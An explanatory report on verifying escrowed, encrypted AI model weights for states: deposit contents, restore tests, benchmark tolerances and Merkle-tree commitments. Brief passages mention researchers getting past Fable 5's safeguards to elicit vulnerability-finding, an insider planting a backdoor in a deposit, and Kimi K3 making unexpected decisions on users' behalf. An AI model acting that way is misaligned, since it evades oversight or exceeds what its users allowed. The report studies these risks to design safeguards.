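# Verifying that escrowed encrypted AI model weights are genuine and usable

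## Why would states want AI models held in escrow, and why would they doubt the deposit?

Model escrow is a proposed way to guarantee a state, the beneficiary, access to an advanced AI model that it does not own. The depositor, either the model's developer or the developer's government, gives one or more custodians an encrypted copy of the model, along with whatever else a user needs to run it. The custodians open the deposit for the beneficiary if agreed conditions are met, such as a cut in its ordinary service. In return, the beneficiary gives something up, perhaps a plan to train a rival model. It then relies on a file that it cannot read unless the deposit is released, which may never happen.

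Governments outside the United States gained a practical reason to want such a guarantee on 12 June 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic received an export control directive on its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

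The models were three days old when the order came. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

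Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, numbering over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Europe waited longer for Mythos. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 only by September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

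Friendly governments tried to bargain in the meantime and got little. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). At the G7 summit in France, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that sharing the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides (The National, 2026). Leaders there discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

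On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign. According to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Viola's first request was for guarantees of future access to advanced American chips and models, but the EU received none, not even informal ones.

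Reiners nevertheless thinks the fear of a "kill switch", an American power to turn off foreigners' AI at will, is overblown. In Reiners's view, the directive was a hasty response to an alleged security flaw, using the only tool the administration had, and a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so in less self-destructive ways than ordering one of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers. Reiners is probably right about the motive, since the order ended up cutting off Americans too. But a ministry that loses a model overnight is in the same position whatever the motive, and even Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee access.

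A written guarantee would depend on the government that issued the directive, whereas states could use a deposit already held by custodians abroad without that government's consent when they needed it. The deposit would have done little good in June, because assembling the keys, finding enough chips and installing the model could easily take longer than nineteen days. Escrow is insurance against a long denial of access. The alternatives are slow or second-best. The EU plans to triple its data-centre capacity over five to seven years, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, and RUSI expects some countries to rely more on models that anyone can download, accepting a lag of months behind the best.

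### Weights, encryption, split keys and hashes

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, which are up to trillions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Customers of a company like Anthropic never receive the weights. They send their questions to computers that run the model under the developer's control, which is why one letter to one company was enough to cut off users worldwide. Someone who has the weights, suitable chips and the right software can run the model without anyone's permission.

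Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a readable file (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). Anyone with the key can recover the plaintext. Without the key, good ciphertext looks like random digits and reveals little beyond its length. This protects the depositor, but it also means that a beneficiary without the key can't distinguish two terabytes of encrypted weights from two terabytes of noise.

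The parties can also split the key among several holders, so that decrypting requires a set number of them to cooperate. Cryptographers call this threshold encryption. Adi Shamir published the classic way of splitting a key in 1979. In his method, if any two holders are to be enough, the depositor draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to draw the line and find the key. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height.

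To require six holders, the depositor replaces the line with a curve

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where k is the key and the other coefficients are random. Holder number i receives the value f(i). Six such values determine the whole curve and therefore k, which is f(0); five leave every possible k equally likely. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes that last statement exact.)

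A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 32 bytes long whatever the file's size. Anyone can compute it with a public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. If two states hash their copies of a deposit and get the same result, they can be confident that they hold the same file, but they still do not know whether it is a model or noise.

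### Proposals for a sealed model shared among states

The proposal closest to model escrow is part of a plan for a treaty organisation that would build AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill sketched the plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a Forethought note of 26 January 2026. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to each founder, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

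With nine founders, that means six would be needed to open the model. The United States could not open it alone, and any four members could keep it shut, but six of the other eight could open it over American objections. The voting rules, by contrast, would give the United States a veto. Major decisions, including the release of a model's weights, need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. A treaty along these lines would have to settle whether the division of keys should give the United States the same veto. It would also have to specify whether the "parts" are pieces of the file or pieces of its key. Splitting the key is easier, because each piece is tiny and every member can store the entire ciphertext as a spare copy.

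MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and qualifies the encryption of the weights with "if technically feasible". The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for instance an American seizure of the project's data centres once AGI exists. If the purpose were instead to guarantee service for the other members, they would need to check different things. When the aim is to stop one country from running the model alone, a corrupted file does no harm, and the danger is that someone has kept a second, readable copy. A beneficiary that counts on the deposit as insurance would expect a second copy to exist, since the developer needs one to serve its customers, but the deposit is worthless to that beneficiary if the file is corrupted.

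The reasons for offering such insurance come from work on benefit sharing, the idea that countries leading in AI should pass some of the gains to others. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing the means of building AI (such as computing power), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. One motive they describe is strategic, since a leading state can make access conditional on adopting common safety rules, and a country that expects to share in the benefits loses less by falling behind in a race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also treats benefit sharing as an inducement to sign a safety treaty, along with joint research and restrictions on trade with states that do not meet the treaty's standards.

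Clare and colleagues also warn that some of these arrangements create a dependence which the leading state can exploit, and June 2026 showed how quickly access over the internet can end. Some states may therefore want the weights themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers transferring them to licensed bodies in each country taking part in a joint project, given sufficiently secure information systems. But a transfer is hard to take back, and the recipient could leave the agreement the next day with the model in its possession. Escrow sits between these two arrangements. The weights leave the depositor's sole control, yet the beneficiary cannot use them until the conditions come about. (A neighbouring idea, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to encrypt weights so that only chosen chips can decrypt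 and run them, which could let a state use a sealed model now.)

Escrow could also be a way for the powerful party to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers having the United States place money or AI chips with a third party and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such collateral works because losing it hurts the depositor. A developer that deposits a copy of its weights still has the original, so it loses little unless someone opens the copy, and even less if the copy is worthless. The deposit is therefore almost no evidence of the depositor's good faith. No scheme of this kind appears to operate between states, and MacAskill's note does not work out how a member would test the part it holds. Anyone designing the checks has to borrow from other fields, such as commercial software escrow, cryptography and arms control.

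### What the beneficiary has to believe

Six claims have to be true before a deposit is worth a concession. Each can fail through dishonesty or through accident.

| Claim | A dishonest failure | An accidental failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deposit is the model in use | The developer seals a weaker model under the name of its best one | An engineer exports the wrong snapshot from training |
| It is complete | The depositor leaves out a small part of the weights | A long file transfer breaks off and nobody notices |
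| The keys open it | The depositor hands out pieces of a key that does not fit the file | Too many holders lose their pieces over the years |
| It runs | The depositor holds back software that the model needs | The software works only on chips that are no longer on sale |
| Nobody has sabotaged it | An insider trains in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger | Compressing the file introduces a weakness that nobody intended |
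| It is current | The developer gives its next model a new name and argues that the agreement does not cover it | New models come out faster than officials can arrange new deposits |

The beneficiary needs all six claims to be true. If it were 95% sure of each one, and the claims were independent, it would be only about 74% sure of them all (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Even that figure is too high if the depositor might cheat deliberately, because a cheat needs to falsify only one claim and will choose whichever the beneficiary checks least. Checking five claims thoroughly therefore adds little assurance if the beneficiary takes the sixth on trust.

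Even the first claim is hard to define precisely. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model but different safeguards. Some of Fable's safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block dangerous requests. While the export controls were in force, Anthropic trained a better classifier, and it announced that Fable 5 would pass blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who used "Fable 5" in July was therefore using several models, in a different combination from the one on sale on 9 June. An agreement that promised a state "Fable 5" would have to specify which of these components it covered, and as of what date.

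Accidents deserve as much attention as fraud, partly because the two can look alike. A missing stretch of weights might be a copying error or a deliberate omission, and a depositor who is caught can always claim it was an error. The depositor's response shows the difference, since an honest one will repair a fault if it learns of it while relations are good. By the time the release conditions are met, relations may have broken down, and the people who could repair the file may be under orders not to help. The beneficiary therefore wants to find faults early, even if it fully trusts the depositor.

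Even with a genuine deposit, a state may still depend on others for computing power. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A state without enough chips of its own could decrypt a perfect copy of a model and still be unable to run it for its hospitals.

### Who might cheat

The developer has the most obvious motive to cheat, because the weights are among its most valuable possessions and competitors could get them through a leak. It could reduce that risk by depositing an older or slightly damaged model, which a careless custodian would accept. The developer also knows the model better than any inspector, so it is best placed to hide a flaw.

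The developer's government may have other aims. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive but complied the same day, which is evidence that the government can impose its aims on an unwilling company. A government could also order a developer to weaken a deposit or skip an update, and could keep the order secret. The government's intentions may also change over the life of the agreement. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. A signal that would be credible if a state's character were fixed can fail because leaders change, and because the same leaders may want more once they have more power. An honest first deposit is therefore weak evidence that later deposits will be honest.

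Custodians, who stand between the two sides, could also undermine the escrow. A custodian that stores the ciphertext could delete it or replace it with another file. A hash computed beforehand would expose the swap but would not restore the original. One that holds a piece of the key could refuse to produce it when it is needed, or sell it to someone collecting enough pieces to decrypt the model early.

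Another beneficiary could do all of this for its own advantage, because a model is worth more to a state whose rivals do not have it. Suppose six states meet to rebuild a key that was split with Shamir's basic method, and one contributes a false number. The other five compute the wrong key, while the cheating state computes the right one from its own true number and the five it has seen. Beneficiaries might also declare a sound deposit defective to avoid their own obligations. An honest depositor therefore benefits from checks whose results an outsider can confirm.

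### Why checking is hard

The obvious way to settle most of these doubts is a restore test, in which the deposit is decrypted, installed and run. If the beneficiary did this on its own machines, it would learn whether the keys and the model work, and it could compare the model's answers with those of the public service. But it would also have the model before the conditions for release were met. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the depositor could never be sure that the beneficiary had not kept a copy of the decrypted weights, and those conditions would no longer protect the depositor.

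Smaller checks reveal less, but they still bring the beneficiary closer to holding the model. Opening a few pieces of the file gives the beneficiary those pieces. Letting it query the sealed model gives it answers, and with enough of them it could train an imitation. A depositor that showed only the file's size would give nothing away, but it would also prove almost nothing. Useful methods therefore answer a narrow question and leak little else.

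An inspector between the two sides eases the conflict but does not remove it, because the beneficiary must trust the inspector's report and the depositor must trust that the weights never leave the inspector's machines.

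## What has to be deposited besides the weights for the model to run?

A restore test can succeed only if the deposit contains the weights and everything else needed to run the model. The public release of Kimi K3 gives a good idea of what else is needed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the weights on 27 July 2026, and many outside firms have since set the model up on their own machines. A state that received a released deposit would be in much the same position as those firms, except that the firms could ask Moonshot for help.

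### From a typed question to an answer

A program called the prompt template adds markers to show where the user's message ends and where the model's reply should begin. It also inserts the system prompt, which contains the service operator's standing instructions, and a list of any tools the model may use, such as web search. Many models come with a template written in a simple text-formatting language, but Kimi K3's is a full Python program, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Another program, the parser, separates the model's output into reasoning, answer and requests to use tools.

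The tokenizer turns text into numbers by cutting it into pieces, called tokens, and looking up each piece in a fixed list, which for Kimi K3 has about 160,000 entries. The weights are useless without this list, though it is tiny by comparison. With the wrong list, the model would receive the numbers of unrelated words and reply with gibberish.

The weights are large grids of numbers, and the architecture description gives the order in which to multiply them and the steps in between. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. In 69 of them, a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of the text that stays the same size however long the text gets. The other 24 access every earlier token individually. Each layer except one also contains 896 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses only 16 for any one token. An engineer who had only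 the weights could work out some of this from the sizes of the grids, but not other details, such as the unusual formula that Kimi K3 applies to numbers between multiplications.

The software needs the number format to read the bytes correctly. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in MXFP4, which uses four bits per weight and one shared scaling factor per block of 32 weights. Software that read the same bytes as ordinary 16-bit numbers would get meaningless values.

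The inference code carries out the multiplications. Its most specialised parts are kernels, short programs that perform one operation quickly on a particular type of chip. The vLLM team and outside contributors wrote new kernels for Kimi K3's unusual parts. Some of these work only on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and other hardware uses slower substitutes. At launch the software depended on so many unreleased components that vLLM offered it only as Docker images, packages that contain a program and everything it needs. A deposit should include such images in full, because instructions that fetch components from the internet could fail years later if a website has closed, or immediately if the depositor's government has blocked access.

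The deposit may also need a second, smaller model. In speculative decoding, the small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than producing tokens one at a time. With Kimi K3 on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips, vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user without the small model and 370 with it. The answers are equally good either way, so a test of quality alone would not reveal that a depositor had withheld the small model.

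Some parts of the deposit affect how the model behaves more than whether it runs. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and advises operators to set firmer limits in the system prompt. Behavior also depends on the harness, the agent software that lets a model run commands, edit files and work through long tasks. Harnesses are partly interchangeable. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another. But the announcement warns that the quality of the model's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. This requirement takes one line to document, but a team that didn't receive it could spend weeks looking for the fault in the weights.

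Safety classifiers raise a similar problem, because they can make the service depend on other models. Fable 5, for example, falls back on the older Opus 4.8 when its classifiers block a request. When Moonshot ran Fable 5 on another programming benchmark, SWE-Marathon, 35% of the tasks triggered this kind of fallback. A deposit that contained Fable 5 and its classifiers but not the older model could not have answered the blocked requests. A deposit without the classifiers would have been less restricted than the product on sale, and the depositor might refuse to hand it over.

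Commercial escrow agents have begun to offer deposits of AI systems. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists the weights, prompts, deployment settings, agent logic, credentials and training data as items to deposit. A state does not need the training data to run a finished model, and demanding it would make an agreement much harder to reach. Credentials matter more, because software that must log in to the depositor's server or check a licence online will stop working when the depositor stops cooperating.

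### How many chips it takes

Chips can multiply weights quickly only if the weights are in the fast memory attached to them, so memory sets the minimum size of the cluster. At one byte each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, and at half a byte they take up 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured Kimi K3's published files at 1,561 gigabytes. The shared scaling factors account for almost 90 gigabytes of the excess over 1.4 terabytes, and most of the rest comes from parts that Moonshot did not compress, including the attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

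| Cluster | Memory | Holds Kimi K3 as published (1,561 GB)? | Would hold it at one byte per parameter (2,800 GB)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 Nvidia B200 chips (one machine) | 1,536 GB | No, about 25 GB short | No |
| 8 Nvidia B300 chips (one machine) | 2,304 GB | Yes | No |
| 32 Nvidia H100 chips (four machines) | 2,560 GB | Yes | No |
| 16 Nvidia B200 chips (two machines) | 3,072 GB | Yes | Yes, with little to spare |

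The memory figures come from Spheron (2026), another cloud company. Spheron counts 743 gigabytes free on the eight B300s, whereas vLLM describes the model as barely fitting there. Both can be right, since the software must also keep data in memory for every conversation in progress, and Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

For efficiency, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips built for AI work) with very fast links between them, which is far more than the minimum. Different tokens need different experts, so the chips constantly exchange data, and a large group with fast links can keep more of the chips busy.

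Small clusters can run the model, but slowly. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 chips with 32 requests at a time. Each user waited more than nine seconds on average for the first token, then received about 9 tokens per second. The whole cluster produced 298 tokens per second, or about 12,600 answers a day at Lambda's setting of 2,048 tokens per answer. That might be enough for a ministry's analysts, but a national health service would need many such clusters. Each of Lambda's chips handled fewer than 100 tokens per second, even counting the tokens in the questions. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a rival to vLLM, mentions about 3,000 per chip in a test with 64 chips. The hardware and settings differed, so cluster size explains only part of that gap.

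Without a cluster, the deposit is practically useless. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which means moving at least 52 gigabytes of weights. A good solid-state disk reads about 7 gigabytes per second, so an ordinary computer reading the weights from disk would need more than seven seconds per token, and over four hours for one of Lambda's 2,048-token answers.

Renting is cheap by a state's standards. On 12 November 2026 Spheron offered a machine with eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, or about $470,000 a year. But this was a "spot" price, so the provider can take the machine back at short notice. A dispute serious enough to release the deposit might also cut off access to rented chips. The beneficiary therefore needs its own chips, or a contract with a provider that the depositor's government can't easily influence. It also needs kernels written for those chips. Google,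 for example, runs its models largely on chips it designed itself, and code written for them would not work on a cluster of Nvidia chips.

The beneficiary also needs skilled staff. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a modest national programme would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, covering domestic machines for running models, control over data, and versions adapted to local languages. They think this is within reach for states that could never train a frontier model, but only if those states have people who can evaluate, adapt and operate the systems. These people must be in place before the deposit is opened, while the depositor's engineers can still train them.

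### Correct weights, wrong answers

Even with enough chips and sound weights, a model can perform badly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, on vLLM with a standard set of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's own service, the same requests produced 1,286 tool calls (structured requests to run a search, for example), all in the correct format. On vLLM, the published weights produced 218 valid calls.

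The engineer found three faults, all outside the weights. The most damaging was that prompts lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because vLLM, as a security precaution, ignored settings that a model's code had not explicitly declared, including the one that adds this marker. Without it, the model tended to continue the user's text instead of replying to it. The second fault turned empty messages into stray code in the middle of the prompt. The third was a parser that discarded usable tool calls for departing slightly from the expected naming pattern.

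After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools the model had not been given. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model to the tools in the request, but vLLM had no equivalent. A deposit made from the public files alone would have lacked the Enforcer, because Moonshot had not published it with the weights.

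Moonshot saw similar problems across the companies that host its models, and began publishing comparisons. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and measures two things. One is the share of tool calls in the correct format. The other is how closely the host agrees with the official service about when to use a tool, expressed as an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

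where P is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's calls that the host made too. After its repairs, the vLLM set-up had P = 82.0% and R = 85.2%, so F1 was 83.6%.

Even a perfect copy would score below 100%, because a model's output is partly random. Moonshot therefore tested its official service repeatedly to see how much the score fluctuated. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, the average score was 84% and the lowest was 82.7%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%.

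In November 2025 Moonshot published results for that version from fourteen outside set-ups. Two missed the pass mark, Groq with 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%. All of Groq's 1,042 tool calls were in the correct format, so it would have passed a check of the format alone. Six other set-ups passed on F1 but made format errors in about a quarter of their calls. For a newer version, Kimi K2 Thinking, two of thirteen set-ups missed the mark. Google's cloud service passed but made format errors in about one call in seven.

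These results do not establish the cause in each case. A host might have compressed the weights further to save memory, for instance. But Moonshot's advice to the hosts is mostly about software versions, naming patterns and enforcing the output format, and the vLLM investigation shows that software alone can do more damage than anything in the November tables. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many poor scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong settings for the randomness of the output, and concludes that publishing a model is only part of the work.

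Developers also make such mistakes with their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a bug in the software that prepares code for Google's chips. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to resolve the faults, even with full access to everything.

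The engineer who repaired Kimi K2 on vLLM knew something was wrong because Moonshot's service did much better on the same requests. A beneficiary that opens a deposit after losing the service could not make that comparison. The deposit should therefore include a large set of questions, with the official service's answers and scores recorded while the service is still available.

### What escrow agents already check

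Companies that depend on a supplier's software have long used escrow in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. They also pay agents to test the deposits. Escode's *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* offers a range of checks from one of these agents:

- The lowest level is a file inventory. In a *Deposit Review*, Escode's staff unlock the files, scan them for viruses, open them in the right programs and list them.
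- In a *Standard Build Verification*, the supplier rebuilds the application from its source code and demonstrates that it works.
- In an *Independent Build Verification*, an Escode consultant does the rebuilding in a new environment and writes down every step, including any fixes the deposit needed.
- The most thorough check, an *Independent Build & Replicate Verification*, also recreates the environment in which the application runs. A representative of the beneficiary can attend and confirm that it works as expected.

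A successful rebuild by the supplier is weak evidence that an outsider could do it, because the supplier's engineer will fill gaps in the instructions from memory, perhaps without noticing. Codekeeper has a similar range of verification levels for AI deposits, and at the top level engineers rebuild and run the system in isolation. Its reason, which applies equally to states, is that an AI deposit can pass every check on its files and still fail because something outside them is missing.

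An inventory is by far the cheapest form of verification. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* advertises a file listing for $295 and an engineer's review of the deposit for $1,095. For encrypted weights, however, an inventory could show only the number and size of the files.

The published failure rates are high, but they come from companies that sell the tests. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. Its undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. Customers may be more likely to request a test when they already suspect a problem, which would inflate these numbers, and the older ones date from well before modern AI. Still, most of these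 suppliers presumably weren't trying to cheat, so a state should expect a first deposit to have something missing. Escode's *Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage* lists typical defects, including missing build instructions and encrypted files without their passwords.

The internet's domain name system has an escrow scheme on a larger scale. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, requires deposits from registrars, which sell the names, and from many registries, which run endings such as .org. The deposits record who holds each name, so that another company can take over if a registrar or registry fails. When RegisterFly, an American registrar, collapsed in early 2007, it left many customers unable to renew or move their names. Registrars' contracts already called for escrow, but ICANN did not put the requirement into practice until later that year.

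Registrars send encrypted deposits to an agent, which decrypts them and runs routine checks. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification* (2022) assigns an error code to each kind of failure, such as a date in the future, a partial update when a full deposit was due, or a record that refers to an entry the agent cannot find. Once a deposit has passed, the agent is not allowed to accept another version for the same date, so a registrar cannot replace a good file with a bad one.

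A custodian of encrypted weights could adopt ICANN's rules on dates, schedules and replacement without decrypting the deposit. Copying ICANN's checks on the contents would require the decryption key, which ICANN's agents hold but an AI developer would be reluctant to give a custodian.

### A manifest and a restore test

The manifest below is a design assembled from the Kimi releases and commercial escrow practice.

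| Part of the deposit | What it includes | What testers should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | All weight files, including any small model for speculative decoding and any fallback model; architecture description; number format | Every listed file is present and loads without errors |
| Text handling | Tokenizer, prompt template and output parser | Sample conversations produce exactly the token numbers on record |
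| Running software | Source code, kernels for the beneficiary's chips, and packaged copies of every dependency | The software installs on machines with no internet connection |
| Instructions and tools | System prompts, agent harness, tool definitions and anything like Moonshot's Enforcer | The model completes a set of tasks that require tools |
| Safeguards | Classifiers and their settings | They block and allow the same test requests as the official service |
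| Access | Passwords and licences that work without the depositor | Nothing tries to contact an outside server |
| Reference results | Test questions, recorded answers, scores and speeds, with the settings used | Testers can repeat each measurement |
| Documentation | Build guide, hardware list, known faults and reports from earlier tests | New staff can follow it without help |

The restore test should begin with empty machines, a copy of the deposit and a team that does not work for the depositor. If the team has to ask the depositor a question, the deposit has failed that attempt. The depositor then adds the answer to the documentation, and the team wipes the machines and starts again. Because the test exposes decrypted weights, the machines need protection against anyone copying them.

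A tokenizer always gives the same numbers for the same text, so testers can require an exact match for text handling. A mismatch points to a faulty template or tokenizer. This check would have exposed the first two faults in the Kimi K2 case before anyone looked at the model's answers. Those answers vary from run to run, so testers need to use statistical tolerances when comparing them.

The tolerances should depend on the number of test questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the difference in score between two runs of the same model has a standard error of at most about √(2p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and a score of 80%, that is 2.5 percentage points, so a restored model that scored two points below the original would not be a concern. With 4,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 points, and a two-point drop would deserve investigation. The agreement should therefore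 fix the number of questions as well as the tolerance. It should also fix the settings for randomness and reasoning effort.

Moonshot's current test suite for hosts, released with the model Kimi K2.6, shows what the questions could cover. It first checks the settings, then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which expose memory faults and compression damage that short tests miss. The suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. A test for a state would take longer because it includes installation and probably a larger model, but it should take days or weeks.

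Each measure needs its own pass mark, because an average would hide failures like Groq's. But every extra measure gives a sound model another chance to fail by bad luck. If the limit is two standard errors below the original score, a sound model fails any one benchmark about 2.3% of the time, and has roughly a one in five chance of failing at least one of ten independent benchmarks. Allowing one repeat of any failed benchmark, with fresh runs, cuts the one in five chance to about 0.5%, while a badly damaged model would almost certainly fail both times.

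To set a speed requirement, the agreement has to name the chips, the number of simultaneous users and the length of questions and answers. Lambda's measurement, which used 16 B200s and 32 requests at a time with 8,192 tokens in and 2,048 out, could serve as a template. A 10% tolerance on its result would require at least 8.4 tokens per second for each user. The questions should resemble the beneficiary's real work, because speculative decoding helps more with predictable text. With Kimi K3, vLLM's small model supplied about 4.7 usable tokens per step on programming tasks and 2.6 on creative writing. Published speeds can also rest on assumptions. For example, SGLang's figures for speculative decoding on B300s use a preset rate of successful guesses instead of a measured one.

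The beneficiary should run the test on the type of chips it would use, even if the model has already passed on the depositor's hardware, and repeat it whenever it replaces the chips or updates the software. SGLang publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on more than ten types of chip, but warns that it has not remeasured the model's accuracy on any of them.

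## How does a hash fix which model was deposited?

A restore test shows that one copy of a deposit worked on one day. The result is useful later only if the beneficiary can confirm that the file in escrow is still the one that passed. Hashes allow this check without revealing the weights. The depositor publishes the hash of the weight file before the test, the testers hash the file they install, and whoever opens the deposit years later can hash it again and compare the results.

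A single hash of the whole file would be enough to fix which model was deposited. But checking even one megabyte against it would require the whole file, and a depositor will not hand over a whole model to have a small piece checked. A Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, allows a piece to be checked without the rest of the file.

### A tree over 2.8 terabytes

Take a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte each. The depositor cuts the 2.8 TB file into 2.8 million chunks of 1 MB and builds the tree from the bottom up:

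1. It hashes every chunk, which gives 2.8 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 90 MB.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 1.4 million.
3. It pairs and hashes these in turn, which leaves 700,000, then 350,000, and so on. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired.
4. After 22 rounds a single hash remains, called the root. (Twenty-one rounds could cover only 2²¹ chunks, or about 2.1 million.)

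The depositor publishes the root and later shows the beneficiary a chunk, say number 1,000,000. The beneficiary hashes the chunk, and the depositor supplies the hash of the neighbouring chunk, number 999,999. The beneficiary joins the two hashes and hashes the pair, then repeats this with one more neighbouring hash at each level. After 22 steps it should arrive at the published root. The proof is 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes in all, and the beneficiary sees no chunk except the one it is checking.

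To pass off a different chunk as number 1,000,000, a depositor would need different data that still led to the same root. At some step, two different inputs would have to produce the same hash, and finding such a pair is infeasible. The same argument applies to every chunk, so 32 published bytes fix all 2.8 terabytes. They also fix the order of the chunks, because swapping two chunks changes the pairs that are hashed. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking AI training, publishes the Merkle roots of model snapshots on a blockchain. It makes the order explicit by hashing each chunk together with its position.

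A hash's precision matters because a tiny change to a model can have a large effect. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which altering a single parameter turned a fair model into an unfair but more accurate one.

### Binding, hiding and salt

The published root is a commitment. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment should be binding, meaning the depositor cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data before it is opened. The tree above is binding but not hiding.

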